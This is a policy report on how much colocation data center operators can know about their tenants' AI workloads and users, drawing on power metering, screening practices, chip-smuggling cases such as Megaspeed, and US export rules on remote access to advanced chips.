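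Power readings are good evidence of whether a tenant's servers are busy. A server draws considerably more power when it works than when it idles, and the meter counts all the electricity the tenant uses. The tenant could run pointless jobs to hide when the real ones stop, but it would pay for the extra electricity. An operator that doesn't meter, or that bills only for committed power and never checks the readings, may not know whether the servers are busy.

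An operator may not be able to tell from power draw whether a tenant is training a model. An accelerator training a model usually works at a constant rate, while one serving users speeds up and slows down with their queries. But an operator sees the load of a whole rack or cage, where the queries of thousands of users can average out. For this reason, *Rented Oscillations* (Alexakis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats the combined demand of serving jobs as nearly constant. A cage serving users around the world could therefore look as steady as one that is training, and a cage running researchers' short experiments might look as irregular as one serving a small customer base.

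Training can also leave a faster pattern, as accelerators alternate between computing and waiting for data. On a single graphics card, Alexakis and colleagues found that a badly optimized training job switched regularly between high and low power, while a well-optimized one drew almost constant power. Their model of a whole facility assumes 0.5 to 5 cycles a second. At one cycle a second, 900 cycles fit between two of Equinix's readings. An operator would need more than ten readings a second to follow the fastest cycles.

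Such meters exist, and they would work best in a building with one tenant. In the model, a single training job that makes up all the computing load causes the facility's demand to swing by 58% of its average. If many unrelated jobs share the building, their swings largely cancel, and the total swing falls to 12%. A fast meter on one cage would separate its demand from the rest of the building's, but it would still not reveal a well-optimized job. Grid companies may eventually push operators to install fast meters, since large swings can disturb the power network.

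A tenant that uses a lot of power but exchanges little data with the internet is more likely to be training a model than serving users. The operator can measure this traffic only if it sells the internet connection itself. Even then, a tenant using a finished model to process a large batch of documents would look much the same.

*Is the workload part of a larger run?* A cross-connect order might show that the tenant has linked two cages in the same building, which suggests one cluster. A link to a telecoms carrier shows almost nothing, since nearly every tenant has one. Equinix doesn't monitor cross connects, according to its contracts. The strongest clue would come from comparing readings across several sites that house the same tenant. If the tenant's cages in three cities all went idle at 2:15 one morning and restarted together an hour later, they would probably be working on the same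 job. Equinix has the readings to do this, though nothing it publishes suggests that it does. An operator with only one of the three cages would just see an outage.

### What research on colocation takes for granted

*Greening Multi-Tenant Data Center Demand Response* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2015) examines emergencies in which grid operators ask large customers to use less power, usually with at least ten minutes' notice. A company with its own data center can switch off servers or move jobs elsewhere, whereas a colocation operator can start its diesel generators or persuade its tenants to use less. The colocation operator can't reduce its tenants' load itself without cutting off their power, and it doesn't know what a reduction would cost them.

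The proposed solution is an auction. The operator announces the total energy cut it needs, δ, and each tenant submits a single bid, *b*. At a price *p* per kWh, a tenant agrees to cut δ − *b*/*p*. The operator then chooses the price and the amount of diesel power that meet the target at the lowest cost.

Suppose the operator needs to cut 100 kWh, diesel power costs 60 cents per kWh, and two tenants bid $10 and $15. The operator's cheapest option is to pay the tenants 25 cents per kWh and use no diesel. The tenant that bid $10 cuts 100 − 10/0.25 = 60 kWh, and the other cuts 40 kWh.

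The operator learns how cheaply each tenant can cut back, but not why. A training run can usually pause for an hour and resume from a saved copy, while a service with waiting users can't. A very low bid from a cage of accelerators would therefore be mild evidence of training, but it would fit other work that can wait equally well, and a secretive tenant could choose not to bid. Chen and colleagues assumed the operator's ignorance without measuring it, but the assumption fits the contracts that operators publish.

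Newer monitoring systems collect finer data but don't change this much. *A Multi-Head Attention Approach for SLA Compliance Monitoring in Data Centers* (Thapliyal, 2026) describes software that predicts when a colocation operator is about to break a service level agreement. This is the part of the contract that sets limits on power, temperature and humidity, and the credits due when conditions go outside them. One sample rule averages a rack's power over five minutes. Up to 30 kW is normal, 30 to 35 kW gives the customer a 5% credit against the monthly charge, and anything higher gives 15%. The software learns from the history of a customer's accelerator racks and tries to warn staff 30 minutes ahead.

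The system uses the contract's rules and sensor readings, but no data about jobs. It tended to underestimate power when the load jumped, which Thapliyal attributes to volatility. A likely reason is that the tenant's engineers decide when to start a job, and past readings may give no sign of it. Thapliyal's test was partly simulated and used one company's private data. The system's temperature predictions were also rough, with errors that typically reached about 6°C against a permitted range of 9°C.

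The software suggests "Cap GPU training jobs" as one response to a power warning. The readings don't show that the racks are training models, so the suggestion depends on what someone already knows or assumes about the customer. The operator would also have to ask the tenant to cap the jobs. Thapliyal expects that large models are trained in the biggest cloud companies' facilities, and that colocation tenants mostly want to run finished models close to their customers. An operator that shared this view would probably assume that a busy AI cage is serving users.

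### What a cloud provider can see that a landlord can't

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that companies that rent out computing could help governments oversee AI without reading their customers' code or data. They say a provider can probably use its billing and technical records to tell what type of work a customer is doing, such as training a large model (workload classification), and roughly how much computing the customer has used (compute accounting).

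To classify workloads, the provider lists the machines it rents that could train a very large model. It collects records from known jobs on those machines and uses them to set thresholds or train a classifier. When a customer rents such machines, the provider verifies the customer's identity, asks what the machines are for and compares the answer with the classifier's result. It investigates unclear cases by hand.

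Heim and colleagues cite a study in which classifiers recognized ten types of AI model from technical records with 95% accuracy, using data on more than 3,000 jobs. They note that classifiers for scientific computing have done about as well, some using only power data. Colocation operators have power data too, but these results may not carry over to them, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so they knew the right answers and used fairly standard software and few kinds of hardware. Heim and colleagues add that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

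A colocation operator lacks most of the records on their list.

| Record | Cloud provider | Colocation operator |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of accelerators | Sets them up for the customer | Estimates them from power, deliveries and repairs, unless the tenant declares them |
| Hours of use | Bills for them | Sees when power rises and falls, if it meters |
| Power | Can measure each server, sometimes each accelerator | Measures circuits or racks, if it meters |
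| Traffic between servers | Runs the network that carries it | Lacks it, since the tenant's own switches carry it |
| Traffic to the outside | Meters it and sometimes bills for it | Has it only if it sells the connection |
| How hard each accelerator is working | Can collect it, with difficulty if the customer rents whole machines | Lacks it |
| Number and type of calculations | Could collect it, but rarely does | Lacks it |
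| Code and data | Normally doesn't look | Lacks them |

The most serious obstacle to recognizing training is that the operator can't see the traffic between servers, which stays inside the tenant's cage. Thousands of accelerators working on one model exchange data in characteristic patterns, while servers that answer separate queries exchange much less. The operator also can't see the type of calculation. AI jobs often use less precise numbers than scientific computing does, but a provider could only tell them apart this way by reading counters inside the chip.

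The operator also has no known jobs to learn from. It could run test jobs on its own accelerators and record their power use, but it would have to guess which hardware its tenants use and how they set it up. The paper's proposal to ask customers for a declaration would also work in colocation, but the operator would have much weaker evidence to check the answer against.

Estimating the most computing a customer could do is easier. Heim and colleagues multiply the speed of the customer's accelerators by the time it has them and an assumed rate of use. By their figures, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force, takes about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of their top speed. At that rate, the 192 H100s in the 250 kW cage would do about 3.2 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, or 0.3% of the threshold. Even at top speed, they would do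 less than 10²⁴.

The operator can therefore set a rough ceiling on what any cage could train from its reserved power and the efficiency of the best chip on sale. It doesn't need to know what the tenant installed, though it would have to revise the figure as chips improve. The operator can use this ceiling to rule out most retail tenants training a very large model alone, but not their contributing to one.

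A cloud customer can disguise training as another workload by using the accelerators inefficiently, though Heim and colleagues expect the wasted money to deter many. A colocation tenant has less to disguise because the operator sees less, but it can't draw 2.5 MW from a 250 kW reservation.

Operators that also sell managed services know more about the customers who buy them. An operator that owns the servers knows the model and number of accelerators. Equinix's *Pricing and Billing* rules let it charge managed customers for consumption above what they ordered, so it has to measure that consumption. Equinix also wrote separate data-processing terms for Equinix Metal, which rented out whole servers. An operator offering such a service is much like a cloud provider. Its customers run all their own software, so it would struggle to see how hard each chip is working, but it knows what it rented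 out and for how long, and it controls the network. Selling these services doesn't give the operator the same information about tenants who bring their own servers.

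## Does the operator know who is really using the rack?

An operator's meters can show that a cage full of accelerators is busy, but the operator knows only the name of the company that signed the contract. Before signing, it can check that this company exists, that it can pay and that doing business with it wouldn't violate sanctions. If the tenant is a GPU cloud, its customers run the jobs, and these checks don't cover them.

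### What an operator checks before signing

Operators seem to publish little about how they screen new tenants, so outsiders mostly have to infer it from contracts and lawyers' advice. An operator needs a legal entity to sign the contract and pay the bills, and it wants to know whether that entity will pay rent for the whole term. If it has doubts, it can ask for security instead of learning more about the business, and it then has less need to ask who will use the servers. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the internal records of Megaspeed, a GPU cloud based in Singapore. One entry covers a seven-year, $897 million lease of 96 MW from the Malaysian operator YTL, with a required bank guarantee of $300 million, about a third of the rent.

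A sanctions check compares the tenant's name with government lists, so it only catches names already on them. US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 over possible breaches of export controls, according to International Business Times UK's *NVIDIA Introduced Alibaba to Alleged Chinese Spy Alice Huang*. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* reports that they did not add it to the Entity List, which bars companies from buying advanced US technology without a licence, until November 23, 2026. A landlord that checked the list before then would not have found Megaspeed on it.

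Some operators also care who owns the tenant. Equinix's terms cover a tenant's owners but rely on the tenant's own promise. An operator that checks the company register may find an entity created to look local. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a Chinese AI developer that registered a company in Kuala Lumpur with an offshore holding company as its parent and three Malaysian directors, so anyone who checked only the directors would have seen a Malaysian business.

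None of this covers the tenant's customers, anyone to whom it sublicenses the space, or people who log in from abroad. The lawyer Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, thinks that operators who merely host tenants' servers may have assumed that US export controls were not a serious concern for them. He now advises them to know which accelerators are in the building, who owns them, who can access them and for what purpose. That would be a much wider check, and his need to recommend it suggests that many operators don't yet do it. (The next section covers how far the law requires it.)

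Even an operator that asked about end users would depend on honest answers. According to the South China Morning Post, Singapore accused several people in early 2025 of misleading server suppliers about who would use the hardware, which went from Singapore to Malaysia. Suppliers of restricted chips have more reason than a colocation operator to ask about end users, yet prosecutors say these suppliers were deceived.

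The user can also change after the operator has finished checking. Huang and Lin describe a Beijing technology firm that took over a lease on 200 AI servers which a Malaysian data center had earmarked for an American cloud company.

### The layers between the building and the job

The Megaspeed reporting shows that several companies can stand between a data center operator and the people using the servers. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents data center space in Malaysia and brings its own servers and chips, according to the country's trade ministry, quoted in The Business Times' *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*. The records that Reuters reviewed include about $300 million of cloud service agreements between Megaspeed's Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries, so computing can change hands inside the group before any outsider buys it.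 Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company, appears in the same records as a frequent customer. It belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which has cloud customers of its own.

| Layer | Example | What it normally knows about the user | What it normally knows about the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building operator | YTL | The tenant's name | Power use and, roughly, the type of hardware |
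| Server owner | Speedmatrix | Its direct customer | Hardware, hours and often enough to guess the type of job |
| Reseller | Apex, if it passes capacity on | Its supplier and its own customer | How much computing it passed on |
| User | Alibaba, or a customer of Alibaba | Itself | Everything |

The example is a composite. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went ahead or who ultimately used the equipment, and the records do not show that every link applied to the same servers.

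Only the user knows for certain what the job is. The server owner is next best placed to know, because it can collect technical records, and Heim and colleagues argue that a cloud provider can often recognize training from them. A server owner that hands over whole machines and collects no such records may know little more about the job than the colocation operator does. A reseller that never touches the servers may know only how many it has resold.

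Server owners do tend to know their main customer's name, because few companies buy tens of millions of dollars' worth of accelerators before finding someone to rent them. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 system, with 72 Blackwell accelerators in each, for about $100 million. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, says that Indosat first secured the Shanghai startup INF Tech as its customer, and that the server maker Aivres had found that customer for it. Indosat therefore wasn't in the dark about who would use the 2,304 accelerators. If the racks were in another company's building, that landlord could have seen at least 3 MW of liquid-cooled hardware arrive without having any contract with INF Tech. (Accounts of this case differ on a basic point. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street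 Journal investigation* has the chips going to China, while Tom's Hardware has INF Tech renting them from Indosat.)

A server owner can know who uses its machines even when an intermediary keeps the user's name out of the contract. The Japanese company Datasection owns accelerators in a data center near Osaka. According to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection*, a Russian summary of a Financial Times report, their only user is the Chinese technology group Tencent, and the Tokyo company NowNaw is the intermediary. Datasection would not name the customer, but it had described a contract partner as one of the world's largest cloud providers, so it presumably knew whom it was serving.

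### DigitalOne and the FBI, 2011

The clearest case of a landlord and a user with no connection to each other involved ordinary web servers. At 1:15 a.m. on June 21, 2011, FBI agents raided a data center in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss hosting company DigitalOne leased space. The New York Times reported the raid that day (Kopytoff, 2011, *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*). A public records request names CoreSite as the building's operator (Mocek, 2011, *Warrant for FBI seizure of CoreSite servers on 2011-06-21*).

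DigitalOne's chief executive, Sergej Ostroumow, said that FBI agents wanted only one of his clients but took servers that "tens of clients" used. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI raid of DigitalOne Web hosting firm knocks out sites* (2011) put the number of affected companies at more than 100. Ostroumow first said that the agents had taken three enclosures, metal frames that each hold a set of thin "blade" servers. Days later, the founder of Instapaper, an article-saving service that had lost a server, reported an email from Sergei Arsentiev, whom he described as DigitalOne's chief executive. Arsentiev wrote that the agents had taken one enclosure with 16 servers, according to Daring Fireball's *The FBI Confiscated an Instapaper Server in an Unrelated Raid* (2011).

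Nobody has shown publicly that the building's operator knew anything about these clients, and it had no need to, since its tenant was DigitalOne. DigitalOne knew which client used which server, and Ostroumow said it had provided the information needed to find the machines behind a particular internet address. He didn't know what the client had done to interest the FBI. An official told Kopytoff that the FBI was investigating a hacker group called Lulz Security at the time, but did not confirm that this was the reason for the raid. DigitalOne therefore knew the user's identity but apparently not the workload, and the building's operator probably knew neither.

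Information also moved slowly between the layers. DigitalOne had no staff in the building. The operator told the company about the raid three hours after it began and gave it an agent's name and phone number. Until then, Ostroumow thought he had a technical fault. Curbed, a property news publisher whose sites ran on the servers, had noticed the outage by about 3 a.m., more than an hour before DigitalOne heard from the operator.

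The other customers found out about their neighbor only because the FBI agents took too much equipment. The bookmarking site Pinboard lost its main database server for about a day and ran with reduced features for about four days, according to its *FAQ About The Recent FBI Raid* (2011). Landlords still "rarely advertise who else is on the floor", Shah and Feldman write in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (2026). They want companies with advanced AI systems to find out who their neighbors are before renting.

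The case is old and did not involve training, but it shows that an investigator with an internet address and the server owner's cooperation can find the right machine. With only the colocation operator's records, the investigator can get no further than the tenant's racks, which may contain dozens of other people's servers.

### Suitcases of hard drives in Malaysia, 2025

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. Huang and Lin report that the drives contained 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model. The engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. The engineers had spent more than eight weeks in China preparing the data and training program, because big changes would be hard to make once they left. They later went home with several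 hundred gigabytes of results, including the finished model's parameters.

Huang and Lin don't give the chip model. If the servers were eight-accelerator H100 machines, they would have contained 2,400 accelerators and needed up to 3 MW. At the rate Heim and colleagues assume, that many H100s would do about 4 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or 4% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the former US order. That would be a substantial training run, though far below the largest.

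The company that rented out the servers knew its customer was Chinese. The developer had first used the same data center in July 2024 through a Singapore subsidiary. Late that year, Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, and the data center asked the developer to sign through a Malaysian entity instead. The two companies thought this might attract less scrutiny. The request led to the Kuala Lumpur company with the three Malaysian directors.

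It is unclear whether there was also a landlord who didn't know who was using the servers. Huang and Lin write of "the Malaysian data center", which could mean a company that owned both the building and the servers or a GPU cloud renting space from someone else. In the same report, a fund buys hundreds of Nvidia servers and puts them in a Malaysian data center to lease to customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, so the building and the servers could have had separate owners. A separate landlord would have dealt with the GPU cloud and seen 300 busy servers, and might have logged four visitors with luggage.

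The engineers carried the drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. As a result, an operator that sold the internet connection would not have seen 80 terabytes arrive. The engineers were wary of customs, so they split the drives among four suitcases. The year before, they had used one piece of luggage. Nothing in the report suggests that they worried about the building's guards.

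The story came out because people involved in the planning talked to reporters. Malaysia's government then said it was verifying the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

### Megaspeed and its landlords, 2024 to 2026

Megaspeed is the largest of the documented cases, and the most disputed. Reuters counted 110 entries worth about $13.3 billion in Megaspeed's records for 2024 and 2025, although the total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. The entries include orders for 2,362 servers with H100s, at $578 million, and 2,248 with the later H200, at $547 million. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits from Apex of $2.12 billion and $1.52 billion for Blackwell systems. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba disputes the US decision to blacklist Apex and says the company never diverted chips in breach of US restrictions.

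US officials suspected that Megaspeed had physically moved chips to China, which would break US export law, and that Chinese companies were using its chips remotely. In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that Megaspeed's chips in Malaysian and Indonesian data centers appeared to serve customers in China remotely, which was not necessarily illegal.

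A year later, the newspaper said that Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in YTL's building in Johor, southern Malaysia. According to *New York Times Alleges Alibaba Used NVIDIA AI Chips*, a summary on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, Alibaba would reportedly first commit to becoming Megaspeed's customer, Megaspeed would use that commitment to raise money for the chips, and a data center operator would then house them. Alibaba and its customers logged in from China over cables running through Singapore.

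If these reports are right, Megaspeed must have known who the real user was, since its main customer's commitment paid for the hardware. What YTL knew is less clear. It called the claims speculative and said that its colocation business supplies space, electricity, cooling and connectivity, but no computing services. That fits the ministry's description of Speedmatrix as a tenant with its own servers. It would explain how YTL could have been unaware of Alibaba's involvement, but it doesn't prove that YTL was unaware.

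Infrawatch, an outside intelligence company, found Alibaba's name on computer systems connected to YTL's network at the site, including software for monitoring data center equipment remotely. YTL could presumably have found it too, had it looked. The name is decent evidence that Alibaba was involved with the equipment, but it doesn't show whether Alibaba was training models there.

Official visits did not settle much about who uses the chips either. In December 2025, Megaspeed said that the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it within six months and found no illicit transfers, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The ministry replied in November 2026 that its visits were routine monitoring and did not clear anyone. Counting the chips can show whether any have been smuggled out, but not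 who uses them, because they look the same whether the user is in Kuala Lumpur or Hangzhou.

Landlords could help detect chip smuggling by metering power. If a tenant has reserved 18 MW but its halls draw almost nothing, the chips it claims to have there are either switched off or somewhere else. Indonesian police who raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 found unused racks and no Nvidia GPUs, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. A landlord that metered those racks would have known they were idle.

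The public record doesn't show any landlord raising concerns. US investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the next month. The New York Times based its investigation on shipment records, company registrations, visits to sites in four countries and more than 30 interviews. Both investigations started with the chips and the company, and got to the data centers later.

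Several landlords each knew about some of the leases, but the full list was in Megaspeed's own files. Besides YTL's 96 MW, Bridge Data Centres had set aside 68.4 MW for Megaspeed, and DayOne had rented 18 MW to Speedmatrix. A landlord checking Megaspeed's credit might have asked about its other leases, but only to see how much it owed.

### When the landlord does know

Landlords usually know more about their big tenants than these cases suggest. A company building a data center for one or two customers has to borrow against their rent, so its lenders want to know who will pay that rent. Bridge told its lenders in February 2026 that the cloud provider Zenlayer would take over Megaspeed's 68.4 MW. DayOne began contacting its lenders on November 24, the day after the US government blacklisted Megaspeed, and said it would end Speedmatrix's contracts within 90 days.

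Lenders often know the customer behind the tenant as well. After the US tightened its chip rules in November 2026, banks delayed or reconsidered billions of dollars of Asian data center loans, and The Straits Times' *Billions in data centre deals grind to halt after AI chip curbs* could match many of them to a Chinese user:

- a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge, whose Malaysian buildings ByteDance uses
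- a $372 million loan to Digital Halo for a Malaysian data center that serves Alibaba
- a $480 million loan to Aolani, a GPU cloud that gets business from ByteDance
- a $300 million loan to GMI Cloud for chips in a Thai data center that Tencent would use.

Two of these borrowers are GPU clouds, so the banks knew the name of a customer as well as the servers' owner. So for projects of this size, the landlord and its lenders usually know the tenant, and often the tenant's main customer too. This is strong evidence that a company could not rent a large campus anonymously.

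This is weaker evidence that they know the workload. A bank that knows ByteDance will use a building can judge whether the rent is safe and, since November, whether the loan might break US rules, without knowing whether ByteDance is training a model there or running one for its users. The landlord knows the general purpose because it had to build for dense AI hardware, but the user can switch from one kind of AI job to another without telling anybody.

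Landlords have also been slow to act on what they know about their tenants, and these two did so only after a government had acted. Bridge removed Megaspeed after the US investigation had begun, and Bridge's lenders then tightened their loan documents to protect themselves against breaches of US law. DayOne presumably knew by then what newspapers had reported, but it kept Speedmatrix for another nine months, until the blacklisting made the tenant a threat to DayOne's borrowing and planned stock market listing.

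Equinix borrows as a company and doesn't depend on any one customer, so its lenders are unlikely to ask who is behind a single 250 kW cage. The 192 H100s that fit within that power limit would cost several million dollars, and a GPU cloud could rent them out without Equinix or its lenders learning the customer's name.

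## Does the law require operators to know what their tenants run?

Mostly it doesn't. Laws on AI and chips impose duties on companies that develop models, sell chips or rent out servers, and a classic colocation operator does none of these. For example, the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 fall on developers, and they don't require a colocation operator to find out whether a tenant is one.

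The nearest thing to an exception is a US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, four days before the US blacklisted Megaspeed. It requires sellers of advanced chips to find out who uses the foreign data centers they supply, and some landlords will have to answer their questions. Those questions are mainly about who the customers are and who owns them, and deal with what the customers compute in only a few places. The table lists the US measures that come closest to covering a landlord.

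| Measure | Does it cover a landlord that owns no servers? | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule on cloud customers (2024) | Probably not | Checks on foreign customers' identity; reports of large AI training | Apparently never made final |
| Approval program for foreign data centers (2024) | Only if the landlord applied | A list of customers; security arrangements; dealings with blacklisted companies | Removed in November 2026 |
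| Export guidance (May 2025) | No, it addresses exporters | Closer scrutiny of data centers above 10 MW | Guidance only |
| Remote access rule (November 2026) | Unclear, and only outside the United States | Checks on who owns the customers; a licence if the use of the chips changes | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Probably not directly | Would let the Commerce Department license remote use of chips | Passed by the House, not by the Senate |

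### The proposal to make cloud providers report training

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule for "infrastructure as a service", or renting out basic computing over the internet. According to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), US providers and their foreign resellers would generally have to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when customers used the service for large AI training runs. Commerce could exempt providers, and could ban or restrict customers from certain countries. If the rule covered colocation, operators would have to find out about such training runs, which they currently have no reliable way of doing.

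The proposed rules probably don't cover colocation. JD Supra's *Deadline to Comment on Proposed Rules* describes the covered service as one that lets customers run software on "servers offered for rent or lease" without taking on the direct costs of maintaining and operating them. A colocation tenant brings its own servers and pays for their upkeep. The draft definition quoted in Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* also refers to customers who can run software "that is not predefined, including operating systems and applications". A colocation tenant can do that too, but on its own machines.

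The limits of the definition were less clear. Wilson Sonsini noted that elsewhere in the proposal Commerce seemed to include proxy services, which relay internet traffic, and domain name resolution, which turns web names into numerical addresses. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* lists network resources among the covered services. On a broad reading, an operator that sells internet access along with its racks, as Hurricane Electric does, might have had to identify the foreign customers who bought that access. The definition would almost certainly have covered renting out whole servers.

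The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected to this vagueness in its comments, arguing that the definition lacked "a coherent and rational scope" and ignored market realities about who has access to customer information. The second objection presumably concerns resale, where the company running the infrastructure may know only the reseller's name. Similarly, a colocation operator whose tenant is a GPU cloud may know only the cloud company's name.

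It was also unclear which training runs would count. Morrison Foerster thought the definition of a covered model might include all sufficiently large models, but the Secretary of Commerce was to set the technical thresholds later.

The proposal had no immediate effect, as Steptoe noted in *Commerce Proposes Significant New Regulations on AI Training and IaaS Providers*. Commerce took comments until April 29, 2024, and does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The proposal partly implemented the 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force. It also implemented an earlier order on cloud providers, so it did not automatically lapse with the AI order.

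### Export law before November 2026

Export law also let the US government ask about data center customers, as a condition of access to controlled chips. In 2024, the Commerce Department opened its data center "validated end-user" program to foreign data centers that wanted these chips. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that applicants had to list their current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it or circumstances were exceptional. They also had to disclose dealings with companies on US blacklists and explain who could enter the building and who could log in to the machines. A colocation operator that applied would presumably have had to name its tenants, while one that didn't apply had no such obligation under the program. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November 2026 rule abolished the program.

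In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to consider licences for certain chips going to China case by case instead of refusing them. One condition, set out in the Federal Register, is that the "ultimate consignee" must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to stop unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) says recipients must vet their own customers and end users, particularly for blacklisted companies and those with ties to foreign militaries. The consignee is the company that ends up with the chips, so in a colocation building it would be the tenant. The condition doesn't require the landlord to check anyone, even if it signs for the delivery.

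These rules mostly did not cover renting out computing outside China. BIS said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It reasoned that the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. A Chinese company that couldn't buy the best Nvidia chips could therefore apparently rent time on them in Malaysia, as Megaspeed's customers are said to have done.

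### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes most of that route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a foreign data center that supplies a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese developer's Malaysian subsidiary counts as Chinese.

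BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation. The limit is 12 million TPP across all the chips that these companies can use. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, exceed the limit, as do five of Nvidia's GB200 racks.

For a landlord, that means about 1 MW of H100 servers, and less power for the newer racks. At the rate Heim and colleagues assume, 758 H100s would do about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, a little over 1% of the 10²⁶ threshold in the former executive order, so the limit can catch projects far smaller than a frontier training run. Of the 2025 deals described earlier, INF Tech's 32 racks in Indonesia come to about seven times the limit, and the 300 servers in Malaysia would come to about three times if they held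 H100s.

BIS's earlier guidance, from May 2025, was much looser. It pointed exporters toward closer scrutiny of data centers above 10 MW, which is enough for about 7,800 H100s. That threshold was based on the size of the data center, but the new limit is based on how much computing Chinese companies get from it. A single hall with a few racks can therefore exceed the new limit, and a 200 MW campus is under it if it has no Chinese users.

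An exporter can't avoid the licence requirement by not asking. BIS expects it to get information about the data center's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data center refuses or can't answer, the exporter must assume the worst unless it can resolve the doubt before shipping. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters should keep records of these checks and, when they ship without a licence, warn the recipient that a later change of use would need one.

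An operator can't always tell from the customer's name whether a licence is needed. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that one is also required when someone uses the computing to train or supply models for companies from these countries. Suppose a Singapore company rents 1,000 H100s, trains a model and delivers it to a firm in Shanghai. The Singapore company's ownership raises no concern, so the data center would discover the problem only by asking what the job was for.

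BIS also made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as tools that only "rank, filter, or suggest commercial products, services, or content". The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS, and a system that generates new content doesn't qualify. Whether the exception applies therefore depends on the workload. A server owner might be able to check the workload from its technical records, but a landlord reading a power meter could not, because a busy cage running video recommendations may look like one generating text.

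### Is the landlord the "operator"?

WilmerHale says that the rule applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including a data center operator that had no part in importing it. If a data center starts supplying Chinese companies above the limit after the chips have arrived, BIS treats the change as a new transfer. According to the preamble, the "owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" must get a licence. That wording fits a company that owns both its building and its servers, but in colocation one company operates the building and another owns the servers.

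A landlord could make a good case that the duty belongs to the tenant. The tenant owns the machines, holds the key to the cage and decides who logs in, so the tenant makes the change of use. Under the usual contract, the landlord doesn't manage or monitor the servers. But the landlord does operate a data center in the ordinary sense, and the chips are inside its locked building. The tenant seems the more likely target for enforcement, at least while the landlord knows nothing. A landlord that learned of unlicensed use and kept supplying power would have a weaker defense.

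The rule will still affect operators, because a tenant can't fill its halls without chips. A cautious chip seller may ask both the tenant and the building's operator whom they serve. The operator can name the tenant and perhaps look up its parent company. In Megaspeed's case, that would have identified Speedmatrix and its Singapore owner, but not Alibaba. To learn who uses the chips, the seller has to ask the company that rents out the servers.

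Exporters now need a US licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Exporters using this exception must still send BIS monthly reports. A colocation operator in Johor, Malaysia, may therefore have a new tenant whose chip supply depends on a US licensing decision.

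Much also depends on how BIS applies the term "data center" to a shared building. Suppose two GPU clouds in the same building each rent 500 H100s to Chinese customers. Each supplies about 7.9 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they supply 15.8 million. If BIS counts the whole building as one data center, they have exceeded the limit, possibly without either tenant knowing. The landlord knows both tenants but not their customers, so nobody has the total.

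The same question affects a control from 2023. BIS now says it already covered any data center where a single company from one of these countries was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than half of the total computing. A Chinese firm could use all of one tenant's cluster but only 5% of the building's computing. Nvidia appears to be applying the test to its buyers rather than to buildings. According to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, the company has indicated that it won't sell to customers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies.

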